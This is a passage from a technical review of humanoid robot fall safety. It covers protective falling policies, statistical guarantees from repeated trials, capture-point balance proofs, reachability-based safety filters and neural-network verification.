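SafeFall's protective policy takes over when the predictor raises an alarm. Its training reward penalizes overloaded joints and contact forces, with the forces weighted 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and 0.5 for sturdy parts such as the torso. Training episodes last only 0.8 seconds, so the impact comes soon after the actions that influence it. The robot learned to lower its pelvis, brace itself with its elbows and turn its hands away from the floor.

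The paper's headline result is a 68% reduction in contact force and a 78% reduction in joint torque compared with continuing to walk. Compared with damping, a more sensible alternative, the reductions are 59% and 57%.

On the real G1, the peak impulse during a fall was 286 newton-seconds, 22% less than with damping. This is close to the 18% reduction in simulated impulse, though the simulated forces were reduced by more. A good landing reduces force more than impulse because a falling body has to lose its momentum however it lands, and landing well mainly spreads that loss over a longer time. The absolute values need some caution, because an impulse of 286 newton-seconds would change the speed of a 35 kg robot by 8.2 m/s, while a drop of 0.7 m produces only 3.7 m/s.

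SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it doesn't cover stairs or ledges, where falls often do the most damage. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) adds vision to handle varied terrain. SafeFall's predictor also needs retraining for each new gait. Its protective policy transferred better, halving the contact force compared with damping when the robot fell while using an unfamiliar gait.

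Xu and colleagues used no separate alarm and trained a single policy to keep the robot balanced, soften its falls and stand it up again. They started with five recordings of people falling and getting up, and reduced these to a few key poses. They then used reinforcement learning to adapt the motion to the robot, with a penalty for hard impacts.

Training also switched the simulated motors off for up to a second at a time. The real G1 regained its balance after its motors produced no torque for half a second.

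The evidence for softer falls is weaker. In simulation, the average peak joint force was 41 to 43 newtons for every version that used the human poses, so the more elaborate parts of the method made little difference to it. The real trials mostly tested getting up. The robot succeeded in all ten attempts on a mat and eight of ten on a slippery sheet, while Unitree's own controller succeeded in ten and seven. The method doesn't use vision, and Xu and colleagues expect it to do worse in situations far from its stored poses.

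### A time budget for a fall

A stiff rod that tips over around its lower end gives a rough estimate of how long a humanoid takes to fall. If θ is its tilt and L its length, the tilt accelerates according to:

θ″ = (3g / 2L) · sin θ

A rod as tall as the G1 (1.32 m), starting at rest and tilted 10° from vertical, hits the floor after 0.88 seconds. A real robot bends and moves its legs, so its time will differ. The time budget below assumes that SafeFall gives 0.41 seconds of warning and that the arms have to turn 1.5 radians at 5 radians per second to protect the head.

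| Event | Time since the fall began | Time left before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt of 10°, past recovery | 0 s | 0.88 s |
| Alarm | 0.47 s | 0.41 s |
| First command from the protective policy | 0.49 s | 0.39 s |
| Arms in place | 0.79 s | 0.09 s |

The alarm comes more than halfway through the fall, and the arms are in place less than a tenth of a second before impact. With SafeFall's most cautious setting, which gives 0.29 seconds of warning, they would arrive 0.03 seconds too late. The earliest setting would get them there 0.38 seconds before impact, but it would also raise nearly three times as many false alarms as the middle one. A hard shove also shortens the fall. An upright rod lands after about 0.6 seconds if the shove sets its middle moving at 1 m/s.

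Computing takes 0.5 to 2 milliseconds, a negligible part of this budget. Most of the delay comes from waiting until the motion clearly differs from a stumble. A monitor for unfamiliar motion could in principle react earlier, because a rope or vine disturbs the sensor readings before the robot starts to fall.

### Staying upright after an alarm

Several teams have looked for responses that keep the robot standing, so that it doesn't have to resort to a protective fall. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) hands control to a balancing policy when it predicts that the robot can't recover, or when the prediction is too uncertain. It raised no false alarms in undisturbed simulated walking or after gentle pushes. Under the hardest disturbances, it predicted failure with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground,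 which leaves time for a protective fall if balancing fails.

Ju and colleagues gave a simulated G1 two backup policies for failed front flips, one that tries to land the robot on its feet and one that makes it fall protectively.

| Response to an alarm | Episodes with a fall | Episodes with head contact |
|---|---|---|
| None, continue the flip | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Always try to land upright | 7.4% | 5.0% |
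| Always fall protectively | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Choose between the two | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The team favours choosing between an upright landing and a protective fall because this protects the robot's head best. However, the robot then fell more than three times as often as when it always tried to land upright, because it attempted an upright landing only when the predicted chance of success was above 87%. Always trying to land upright might well be safer for somebody standing beside the robot. On a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, the upright landing worked in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall spared the head and hands in 12 of 16.

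An operator's stop command poses the same choice. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to bring a G1 robot to a standstill, along with two networks that estimate whether it can. In simulation, the policy stopped the robot successfully from 96.4% of starting states taken from human motion. Their rule lets the robot attempt the stop only if both estimates have been favourable for five control steps in a row. Otherwise it switches to damping and falls.

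In a test with 16,161 stops, always attempting to stop would have caused 797 falls. The rule wrongly approved only 31 of those, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. Counting deliberate falls, the robot would have fallen 2,288 times, nearly three times as many. The rule is therefore worth using only if a deliberate fall is much milder than a failed stop. In Meng and colleagues' tests, damping lowered the peak contact force by only 22% compared with continuing to walk, so the rule would make more sense with a better protective fall.

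Long and colleagues also stopped a real G1 in 150 trials, at the moments when their danger estimate was highest. The robot failed in 28 of 30 trials of the motion rated most dangerous, about half of the trials of the next most dangerous, and 5 of 90 trials of the other three. But they hadn't recorded the robot's pose and inferred the failures from the same two estimates they were testing, so this confirmation is weaker than it appears.

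Some problems need a milder response. In *PROOF* (2026), a legged robot stops using its depth camera when its estimate of the terrain becomes too uncertain, and walks by proprioception alone. Cheng and colleagues scale back commands that a quadruped with an arm can't safely follow. In simulation, this raised the robot's survival rate from 4.7% to 46.9% when it was told to reach for targets behind it, although the arm missed by 79 cm on average. Scaling back the speed command might also help a robot at the end of a taut rope, because its legs would pull less hard, but Cheng and colleagues tested only unusual commands and sensor errors.

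### Protecting people as well as robots

The studies of protective falling measure damage to the robot. SafeFall's reward has no term for people nearby, and its robot sometimes turns its waist by 180° or thrusts out its elbows as it falls. These movements could hit someone who would have been safe beside a robot that simply collapsed. Even a warning of 0.7 seconds gives a bystander very little time to notice it and step away. A fall policy for shared spaces would need to take people's positions as input and direct the fall away from them.

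Padding works without any warning of a fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) simulates falls caused by pushes, slips, collisions and power loss, and uses the impact forces to decide where a humanoid needs protective material and how thick it should be. Unlike a protective policy, the padding still works when the motors have lost power.

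## Statistical guarantees from repeated trials

Many of the tests described so far ended without a failure. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the number of trials, and a short calculation gives the failure rates that it rules out.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that a robot has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and that no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject every value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't reject is:

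p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this rule is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure probability is at most 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. The 95% means that, whatever the true failure probability, a tester who uses this rule will state a limit below it in at most 5% of tests.

The formula gives a sobering view of some earlier results.

| Test without a failure | Trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
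|---|---|---|
| HAFO's hanging humanoid, if it had only one attempt | 1 | 95% |
| Retrained biped on an oiled plastic sheet | 5 | 45% |
| Humanoid getting up from a mat | 10 | 26% |
| Quadruped with a vine detector, second set of obstacles | 12 | 22% |
| Simulated quadruped under random pushes | 1,000 | 0.3% |

If some trials fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the highest rate at which that many failures or fewer would still occur at least 5% of the time. In 300 trials, one failure raises the limit from 1% to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. The 28% limit on RAPT's false-alarm rate came from the same rule.

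If a robot in continuous use runs for T hours without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/T per hour. Showing that it fails at most once per million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours. Running around the clock, one robot would need more than three centuries, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the manufacturer changes the software.

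The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. In their 2025 work on repeatability, Weng and colleagues note that real robots commonly drift over repeated motions, which breaks both assumptions. The number of robots matters too. Three hundred clean trials on three robots are good evidence about those three, but if a manufacturing fault made some robots fall every time, three sound robots would rule out only a fault that affects more than 63% of the production run.

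### Limits from simulated runs

Simulated trials are much easier to run in large numbers. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives performance limits for any policy that can run in a simulator with random conditions. The limits use only the final score of each run, so they apply however complicated the robot or policy is. For falls, the limit comes from the rule above, so 3,000 runs without a fall give an upper limit of 0.1% on the fall rate.

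Other limits apply to a cost, which is any number that measures how badly a run went. Suppose the cost is how far a robot strays off course after a push, and testers cap it at 2 m. To limit the average cost, they replace a share ε of the best runs with the worst possible cost:

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 3,000 runs, ε is 2.2%. If the robot strays by 0.10 m on average, the limit is about 0.14 m.

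The same correction raises the limit much more for the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst runs. A share of 2.2% of all runs is almost half of the worst 5%, so testers have to treat 45% of these worst runs as 2 m failures. If the other 55% average 0.5 m, the limit is 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 1.2 m. With fewer than 600 runs, the method cannot give a limit below the 2 m cap.

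Bounding a percentile takes far fewer runs and doesn't require a cap on the measured value. The largest value in 59 runs is an upper bound on the 95th percentile, again with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 runs fall below that percentile is less than 5%.

Vincent and colleagues checked the formulas on simple simulated robots, recalculating each limit 1,000 times from a fresh batch of 100 runs each time. The limits held at least as often as the formulas guaranteed. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, compared its safety certificates with results from ten million simulated runs per environment and found them correct in every case. Both checks support using these methods when their mathematical assumptions hold.

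The guarantee assumes that the policy was not chosen using the same trials, an assumption that is easy to break by accident. A team that tests 20 versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best limit has probably picked a lucky one. In the worst case, the confidence in that limit falls from 95% to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by requiring higher confidence for each version. To certify a 1% failure rate, each of the 20 versions then needs 594 clean runs instead of 299. A team that reports only its best policy should therefore also report how many it tested.

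### When real conditions differ from the simulation

The limits hold for the real robot only if the simulator reproduces reality exactly, including how often each condition occurs. The total variation distance between real and simulated conditions is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event. If this distance is 0.05, the real fall rate can be up to 5 percentage points higher than the simulated one.

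After 3,000 clean simulated runs, the limit for the real robot is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. Three million more clean runs would lower it only to about 5.0%.

Vincent and colleagues use a narrower measure that counts only harmful changes in the cost. For falls, this is the real fall rate minus the simulated one, and they add it to the limit in the same way. In their tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the adjusted limits held whenever the actual difference was within the allowance. For percentiles, the adjustment can make a limit impossible to obtain. With an allowance of 0.05, a limit on the real 95th percentile requires the simulated 100th, which no finite number of runs can provide.

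They acknowledge that the allowance may be hard to specify. For falls, the problem is close to circular, because measuring the difference requires knowing the real fall rate, which is what the tester wants to limit. If the simulated robot never falls, the tester needs 59 real trials without a fall to show that the real robot falls at most 5 percentage points more often. Those 59 trials would show that the real fall rate is at most 5% even without the 3,000 simulated runs.

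Comparing the conditions themselves is no easier, because the tester would need to know how often each combination of physical values occurs in use. A single mechanism missing from the simulator also sets a minimum distance between simulated and real conditions. If ropes catch the robot on 5% of real walks and the simulator contains no ropes, that distance is at least 0.05, however well everything else matches.

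Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap between simulation and hardware for a walking quadruped, with an automated search that used earlier results to choose the next test. The gap differed enough between environments to tell them apart, so a gap measured on a laboratory floor may not hold outdoors.

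### Mapping where a robot is safe

A single failure rate can hide a dangerous combination of speed and push direction. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, looked for the range of conditions in which a robot is safe. They tested six controllers on three simulated two-legged robots: the planar Rabbit, Cassie and the humanoid Digit.

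For pushes, they divided the conditions into cells 0.2 m/s wide in walking speed and 5 N wide in forward and sideways force. The procedure starts by treating a large set of cells as safe. It picks a cell at random and simulates up to ten seconds of walking. After a fall, it removes the cells that the robot passed through, together with any that led to them, and sets the count of clean runs back to zero. It stops after N clean runs in a row that reveal no new cells, where:

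N = ln β / ln(1 − ε)

Solving the formula for a clean record for the number of trials, N, gives 342 when ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001. With 99.9% confidence, a randomly chosen start in the resulting set of cells leads to a fall at most 2% of the time. For one Digit controller, the whole search took 619 runs on average.

The stated confidence may be slightly too high, because each restart gives a set that is still unsafe another chance of up to 0.1% to pass. After 100 restarts, the chance of a wrong result could in principle approach 10%. The search seemed stable in practice, though, as five repeats of a test of sudden speed changes, with a looser ε of 0.05, gave identical sets for every controller.

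The maps revealed some odd weaknesses. One robot survived 100 trials with a forward or backward force of 40 N combined with 25 N from the left, but fell in 5 of 10 trials when the 25 N came from the right. Cassie's resistance to pushes from the left and right depended on its speed. Weng and colleagues suspect that the cause is a sideways drift of less than 5 cm in ten seconds, to the left at 0.2 m/s and to the right at 0.4 m/s.

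Another Cassie controller coped when the speed command switched between high and low slowly or very quickly, but fell at frequencies in between. The real Digit, running its manufacturer's controller, had a similar problem when an operator moved the joystick back and forth, though a firmware update appears to have fixed it. Testing only a few frequencies could easily miss this kind of problem.

The guarantees hold only if conditions that don't define a cell, such as floor friction or the moment in the stride, vary in use as they did in the test. Adding friction to the map removes this assumption for friction but multiplies the number of cells.

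### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a limit for the next run's score instead of a long-run failure rate. An engineer collects a score from each of n normal runs. If the next run is exchangeable with these, meaning that every order of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it exceeds the highest of 199 earlier scores is therefore at most 1 in 200.

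This works well for setting a monitor's threshold. If the threshold is the highest score from 199 normal walks, the next normal walk has at most a 0.5% chance of causing a false alarm. That figure is an average over all the sets of 199 walks the engineer might have recorded. For the threshold actually chosen, the same formula as before gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the false-alarm chance, with 95% confidence.

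The method can also set the rate of missed alarms, using scores from recorded failures. The guarantee requires future failures to resemble the recorded ones, so a threshold set with trips and pushes does not guarantee that rate for failures caused by vines. Motors that heat up during the day also break exchangeability, because later runs then differ from earlier ones.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to each situation. If a tenth of the walks are on grass, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.5% could be 5% on grass and zero on concrete. In *Data-Driven Safety Verification for Legged Robots*, Ahn, Bang and colleagues (2022) estimate whether each motion will be safe before the robot makes it. They train the estimate in simulation and correct it with real runs. It is more specific than a conformal limit, but it has no guaranteed error rate.

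### Certifying a policy with its own training data

The limits so far assume that engineers fixed the policy before the test. If they train on the same runs, a record without failures may only show that the policy has adapted to those runs. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") account for this by becoming looser the more the policy learned from the data.

*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) applies the idea to robots. Engineers choose a probability distribution over policies before training, called the prior, and training changes it into another, called the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, give a standard form of the bound. If policies drawn from the posterior never fail in N training environments, it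 becomes:

failure probability ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / N)

With N = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.26% if training changed nothing (KL = 0), 0.6% if KL is 10, and 3.5% if KL is 100. Training can move a large neural network so far from a vague prior that the limit becomes useless.

Tasdighi and colleagues reduce the penalty in the bound by splitting the evaluation data into portions and using each portion to build the prior for the next. In simulated locomotion tasks, more splits gave tighter bounds. These bounds apply to the reward a policy earns, so a policy with a good bound could still fall occasionally. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) uses generative models to build a better prior and keeps the real environments for computing the bound.

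PAC-Bayes bounds assume that future environments come from the same distribution as the N environments in the data. The bounds hold for a policy drawn at random from the posterior, so they don't automatically cover the single fixed network that most walking robots run.

### Adding a few real trials

Recent methods use real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat each real trial in simulation with matching conditions:

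estimate = average of all simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If the robot scores 0.90 overall in simulation, but real scores are 0.08 lower than simulated ones in the paired trials, the estimated real score is 0.82. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in this correction.

The tests used a robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulations, the width of the confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the real trials. The correlation between paired scores was 0.72. In another test it was about zero, and the simulations saved no real trials. The method helps only when the differences within pairs vary less than the real scores do.

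That condition is hard to meet for falls. Suppose a robot falls in 2% of real trials and 2% of simulated trials, but the real and simulated falls are unrelated. The differences between paired real and simulated results then have twice the variance of the real results, so the method gives a less precise estimate than real trials alone. To improve the estimate, a simulator would have to predict which individual pushes cause a fall, not just the overall fall rate. The Digit tests suggest this is difficult, since almost identical hits had different outcomes.

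Chen and Weng removed the need for pairs in August 2026. Their method imagines a gambler who bets against every possible value μ of the true average. The gambler starts with one unit of money, chooses a stake λ before each real trial, and then multiplies the money by:

1 + λ · (result − μ)

If μ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore reject any μ against which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. Simulators only help choose the stakes, so a poor simulator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The tester can also stop at any time, even as soon as the result is good, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

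An earlier paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), used similar bets to obtain estimates without a confidence interval. Chen and Weng's tests included a humanoid following speed commands and a quadruped hit by a pendulum. In these tests, the new intervals were about half as wide as those of other valid methods, but only 10% narrower with ten or fewer real trials. Three simulators of the actual humanoid worked about as well as hundreds of generic ones.

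For rare falls, however, betting gives no tighter a bound than the basic formula. The largest allowed stake multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − μ) after each clean trial, so the money reaches 20 exactly when (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 0.05. The same limit applies to any method that uses only the results of real trials. A robot with a true fall rate of 0.9% gets through 300 trials without a fall 6.6% of the time, so a method that always claimed a rate below 0.9% after 300 clean trials would be wrong more often than the allowed 5%. To claim a rate below 3/n after n clean real trials, a tester has to make an assumption about how good the simulator is.

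### Small risks add up

A failure rate per trial can make a controller sound much safer than it is. A limit of 0.1% per ten-second run allows a 30% chance of at least one fall in an hour, because an hour contains 360 such runs and 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰ = 0.30. Three thousand clean ten-second runs amount to only about eight hours of walking.

In *SwingBot*, Xiong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested a real 10 kg humanoid that swings along overhead bars on hooks attached to its wrists. They ran five trials of up to eight swings in each condition, ending each trial at the first failure. If swings succeed independently, each with probability s, the chance of eight successes in a row is s⁸.

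| Condition | Successful swings | Predicted chance of eight in a row | Complete trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26 of 28 | 55% | 3 of 5 |
| 1 kg load | 22 of 25 | 36% | 2 of 5 |
| Pushes or pulls | 26 of 29 | 42% | 2 of 5 |
| Different bar spacings | 32 of 34 | 62% | 3 of 5 |

With pushes or pulls, 90% of individual swings succeeded, but fewer than half of the trials were completed. The predictions match the results closely, partly because both come from the same trials. The failure rate is also very uncertain, since three failures in 29 swings are compatible with a rate of up to 25% per swing. At that rate, the chance of completing eight swings would be only 10%.

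The swings probably weren't independent either. Xiong and colleagues report that failures generally came after several swings, when the shoulder motors had heated up and lost torque. But in the normal condition, the counts imply that the two failed trials ended on their second swing on average. Either the motors were still warm from earlier trials or heat wasn't the only cause. If heat raises the risk with every swing, s⁸ is a poor predictor of success on longer routes, and only full-length trials can certify performance on them.

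### A clean record and an adversary that always wins

Shi and colleagues' simulated quadruped survived 1,000 trials under each random push test, but their trained adversary toppled it every time. Both results can be right because the disturbances came from different distributions. The 0.3% limit from 1,000 trials without a fall applies to the average failure rate over the random pushes in the test. A sequence that always topples the robot but occurs once in a billion trials adds only one billionth to that average.

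The total variation distance between the random pushes and the adversary's is close to 1. Adding that distance to the 0.3% limit on the failure rate gives about 100%, so the adjusted limit is uninformative. Testers could obtain a 1% limit by running 300 trials against the adversary without a failure, but it would apply only to that adversary. Another adversary trained later against the same robot would produce a new distribution of pushes, which the 1% limit would not cover.

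Importance sampling uses deliberately hard tests to estimate how often a controller would fall in ordinary use. Testers choose severe disturbances more often than they occur in use, then give each fall a weight of p/q, where p is the probability of that disturbance in use and q is its probability in the test. Suppose hard shoves occur on 0.1% of walks but in half of 1,000 simulated tests, and 100 tests end in a fall, all after hard shoves. Each fall has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated fall rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. Ordinary sampling would probably have produced no falls in 1,000 tests.

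The result depends directly on p. If hard shoves are ten times as common as the testers assumed, so are the falls they cause. Nobody has published how often people shove robots in use, and Weng and colleagues doubted in 2022 that testers could justify such figures. The 2025 repeatability study also reran a published importance-sampling test for automated cars and got clearly different risk estimates each time.

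### What trials can certify about pushes and tethers

A certificate for pushes has to specify the robot, the software, the floor and the distribution of pushes. For example, a manufacturer could certify that a robot walking at up to 1 m/s on a hard floor falls after at most 1% of pushes of up to 15 newton-seconds, with the direction, height and moment in the stride drawn at random. Certifying this would take 299 pushes of the real robot without a fall, or 473 with one fall. Digit received 36 pushes in total, so such a test would be laborious but practical.

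A 1% limit on the fall rate would still be an average over all push directions. If one eighth of the pushes come from the left, the robot could fall after 8% of those and after none of the others. Establishing a separate 1% limit for each of eight directions takes about 2,400 pushes without a fall. Comparing two policies often takes fewer trials. Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes about 57 matched pairs of trials, according to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Yeom and colleagues' hardware test used ten torso pushes per policy, which is far too few to detect a difference of that size.

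Testers should randomize a tether's conditions rather than its force, because the force depends on what the robot does. These conditions include the rope's stiffness and slack, where it attaches, how fast the robot is walking when the rope goes taut, and whether the rope suddenly releases. About 300 trials without a fall would then support a 1% upper limit on the fall rate for that kind of rope. The 1,000 simulated trials in the leash study by DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang put the fall rate of its learned policy below 20%, but only for those simulated tugs.

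Trials in ordinary use can cover hazards that nobody listed. A robot that walks randomly chosen woodland routes will meet vines as often as they occur there, so its record includes them without anyone modelling a vine. The Southampton recordings don't provide such a limit because they were made in deliberately difficult places. A new wood, or the same wood in another season, would need its own trials.

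A few hundred real tests are enough to certify a failure rate of around 1% per push or per rope incident. Showing that no push below a certain strength will ever topple the robot requires a mathematical proof, because repeated trials could miss the one combination that does.

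## Mathematical proofs and safety filters

Engineers can prove that a simplified standing robot withstands every possible sequence of pulls up to a stated strength.

### A standing robot that provably keeps its balance

The linear inverted pendulum reduces the robot to a single mass m at a fixed height h. Let x be the mass's horizontal distance from the centre of the foot and v its speed. The ground pushes on the whole sole, but the push acts as if it came from one point, the centre of pressure p. By working its ankles, the robot can shift this point anywhere from the heel at −d to the toes at d. If an outside force f pulls horizontally on the mass, then:

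acceleration = ω² · (x − p) + f/m, where ω² = g/h

Position alone doesn't determine whether the robot will fall, because a robot that leans forwards may already be moving back. The capture point combines position and speed:

ξ = x + v/ω

*Dynamic Walking* (2020), a review of two-legged robots, describes the capture point as the spot where the robot must step to come to a complete stop. In this model, the robot can balance without stepping only if the capture point lies within the area its feet span, according to *Instantaneous Capture Input for Balancing the Variable Height Inverted Pendulum* (2021).

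Combining the two formulas gives the motion of the capture point:

dξ/dt = ω · (ξ − p + f · h/(m · g))

The capture point moves away from the centre of pressure, so the robot holds it back by pushing from further out. Suppose that the outside force never exceeds F in either direction. The robot can then keep its balance without stepping, for as long as it likes, from any state with:

|ξ| ≤ d − F · h/(m · g)

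The proof only has to check the edges of this range. At the front edge, the robot shifts p to its toes. Even under the full force F, the terms in the brackets then cancel to zero, so ξ can't move further forwards. At the back edge, the robot shifts p to its heel, which stops ξ from moving further back in the same way. Because v = ω · (ξ − x), the mass always moves towards the capture point, so a mass that starts above the foot stays there.

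For a robot of 35 kg with h = 0.7 m, d = 0.1 m and F = 20 N, the limit is:

0.1 − (20 × 0.7)/(35 × 9.81) = 0.059 m

The safe set therefore extends 5.9 cm either side of the centre of the foot. It can't be any larger, because if the capture point is 1 cm beyond the edge and the force keeps pulling outwards at 20 N, its distance past the edge doubles every 0.19 seconds even with the pressure at the toes.

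An upright robot at rest has ξ = 0. If a shove sets it moving at 0.22 m/s, an impulse of 7.8 newton-seconds, it can still resist any later pull of up to 20 N. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the largest impulse the robot can absorb without stepping when no pull follows as m · ω · d, which is 13.1 newton-seconds here. A common training push of 0.5 m/s delivers 17.5 newton-seconds, so this robot would have to step or use its upper body.

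Some of the model's omissions make it too conservative, because a real robot can step, swing its arms, or bend and straighten its legs. *0-Step Capturability, Motion Decomposition and Global Feedback Control* (2019) shows that a robot modelled as a pendulum of variable height can balance without a step exactly when part of its contact surface lies below the path its centre of mass would follow in free flight.

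Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It shifts the centre of pressure instantly, while real motors have delays and torque limits. Its ground is flat and hard, and its feet never slip. The example also uses a foot that extends equally far in front of and behind the ankle. With only 5 cm of foot behind the ankle, the safe set would extend 0.9 cm backwards.

The robot also has to know where its capture point is. With a centre of mass at 0.7 m, the 3° orientation error that Shi and colleagues measured on ANYmal would shift the estimated capture point by 3.7 cm. A program could then confirm that the robot is inside the safe set only if the measured capture point were within about 2.3 cm of the centre.

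### Reachability analysis

Few robots have a safe set that fits in one formula, but a computer can calculate the set numerically. Reachability analysis does this by treating safety as a game between a controller and a disturbance. It needs a margin function, which is positive when the robot is well clear of a fall and negative when it has fallen. The value V of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller makes its best moves and the disturbance makes its worst:

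V(state) = min{ margin(state), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

Here u is the controller's action and d is the disturbance, which may depend on u. The computer starts with V equal to the margin and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The states where V is at least zero form the largest possible safe set.

For the pendulum, the set shrinks as the calculation covers more time. The calculation can treat a capture point beyond 10 cm as failure, because no shift of pressure can bring it back. Over 0.2 seconds, the robot can avoid failure under the worst 20 N pull from any capture point within 7.9 cm. Over one second, the limit falls to 6.0 cm, and over longer periods it settles at 5.9 cm. A robot with its capture point at 7 cm therefore passes a 0.2-second check, although a steady pull would topple it.

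Once V is known, a safety filter can use it. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) describes the usual rule. While V is positive, the filter leaves the policy's action unchanged. When V reaches zero, the filter substitutes the closest action that stops V from falling further. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there under any disturbance within the bound, whatever actions its policy outputs.

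The calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A quadruped has 36 variables: six for the position and orientation of its body, twelve for its joint angles, and a speed for each of those eighteen. A grid with only ten points per variable has 10³⁶ cells. At a billion cells per second, a single pass over the grid would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years. Leaving out the robot's location, height and heading, as some learned controllers do, still leaves 10³² cells.

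Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) report in *Gameplay Filters* that exact methods can handle only five or six variables in practice. Lin and colleagues get around this limit by treating a walking quadruped as a simple vehicle with a position and a heading. They treat everything the simple model gets wrong, such as a slipping foot, as a disturbance, and the robot estimates its size from recent motion. This protects the robot from walking into obstacles, but the walking policy still has to keep it upright. Because the estimate is based on recent motion, it also can't account for the pull of a slack rope that is about to go taut.

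### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function does not need the grid. Engineers propose a function B that is positive inside a safe set and negative wherever the robot has failed, then prove that some action always keeps B from falling too fast. A typical condition is that B may lose at most 10% of its value per control step, whatever the disturbance, so a positive B never drops below zero.

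For the pendulum, B can be the distance from the capture point to the edge of the safe set, 0.059 − |ξ|. If the capture point is 3 cm forward of the centre, the 10% rule requires the centre of pressure to be at least 3.3 cm forward for the next 20 milliseconds. If the policy outputs 2 cm, the filter raises it to 3.3 cm. When the capture point reaches the edge of the safe set, the rule requires the centre of pressure to be at the toes, 10 cm forward. The filter becomes stricter gradually, which avoids a sudden switch between walking and rescue.

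The safe set of a barrier function can be smaller than the one from reachability analysis, because it has to be safe but not as large as possible. Finding a suitable function is difficult. Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no general recipe, so engineers design barriers by hand, search for them among polynomials, or learn them from demonstrations.

Lyapunov functions can instead prove that the robot returns to a chosen posture. Such a function resembles energy in that it is zero at the target posture, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing under the controller. For the pendulum, ξ² works if the robot places its centre of pressure at 2ξ. Without an outside force, dξ/dt is then −ω · ξ, and the capture point's distance from the centre halves every 0.19 seconds. Under a steady 20 N pull, the capture point settles 4.1 cm from the centre, still inside the safe set.

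A barrier function alone would allow the robot to sway indefinitely near the edge of its safe set. A Lyapunov function shows that the robot recovers, and can also identify a region around a stable stance from which recovery is certain. Some learned filters treat such a region as safe.

### Verifying a network and its contacts

These proofs require knowing what the controller will do in every state. If the controller is a neural network, a program called a verifier can calculate limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs.

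Suppose a neuron outputs 2a − b if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a and b each lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 2. A verifier computes such ranges layer by layer. The limits are guaranteed to hold but are often too wide. If a later neuron subtracts this output from itself, the answer is always zero, but simple range arithmetic gives −2 to 2. Verifiers reduce the problem by tracking how values depend on each other and by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges.

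Splitting can require a lot of computation. The policies of Nguyen and colleagues have three hidden layers of 256 neurons each. If each neuron can be on or off, there are up to 2⁷⁶⁸ patterns, or about 10²³¹. Small input ranges fix most neurons in one state, so a verifier rarely has to check anywhere near that many.

Even a perfect result about the network doesn't show that the robot stays up, because the verifier must also calculate how the range of possible states changes under the robot's physics, 50 times for each second of walking. If overestimation widens the range by 5% per step, the range is more than eleven times too wide after one second, and the verifier can no longer rule out a fall that would never happen.

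Contact makes proofs harder because the equations of motion change whenever a foot lands or lifts. Four feet can be on or off the ground in 16 combinations, so 50 control steps allow up to 16⁵⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. An undisturbed gait uses very few of these sequences, but a trip can produce almost any of them. A rope that can be slack or taut doubles the number of combinations at every step. Joint speeds also jump when a foot strikes the ground, which breaks methods that assume smooth motion.

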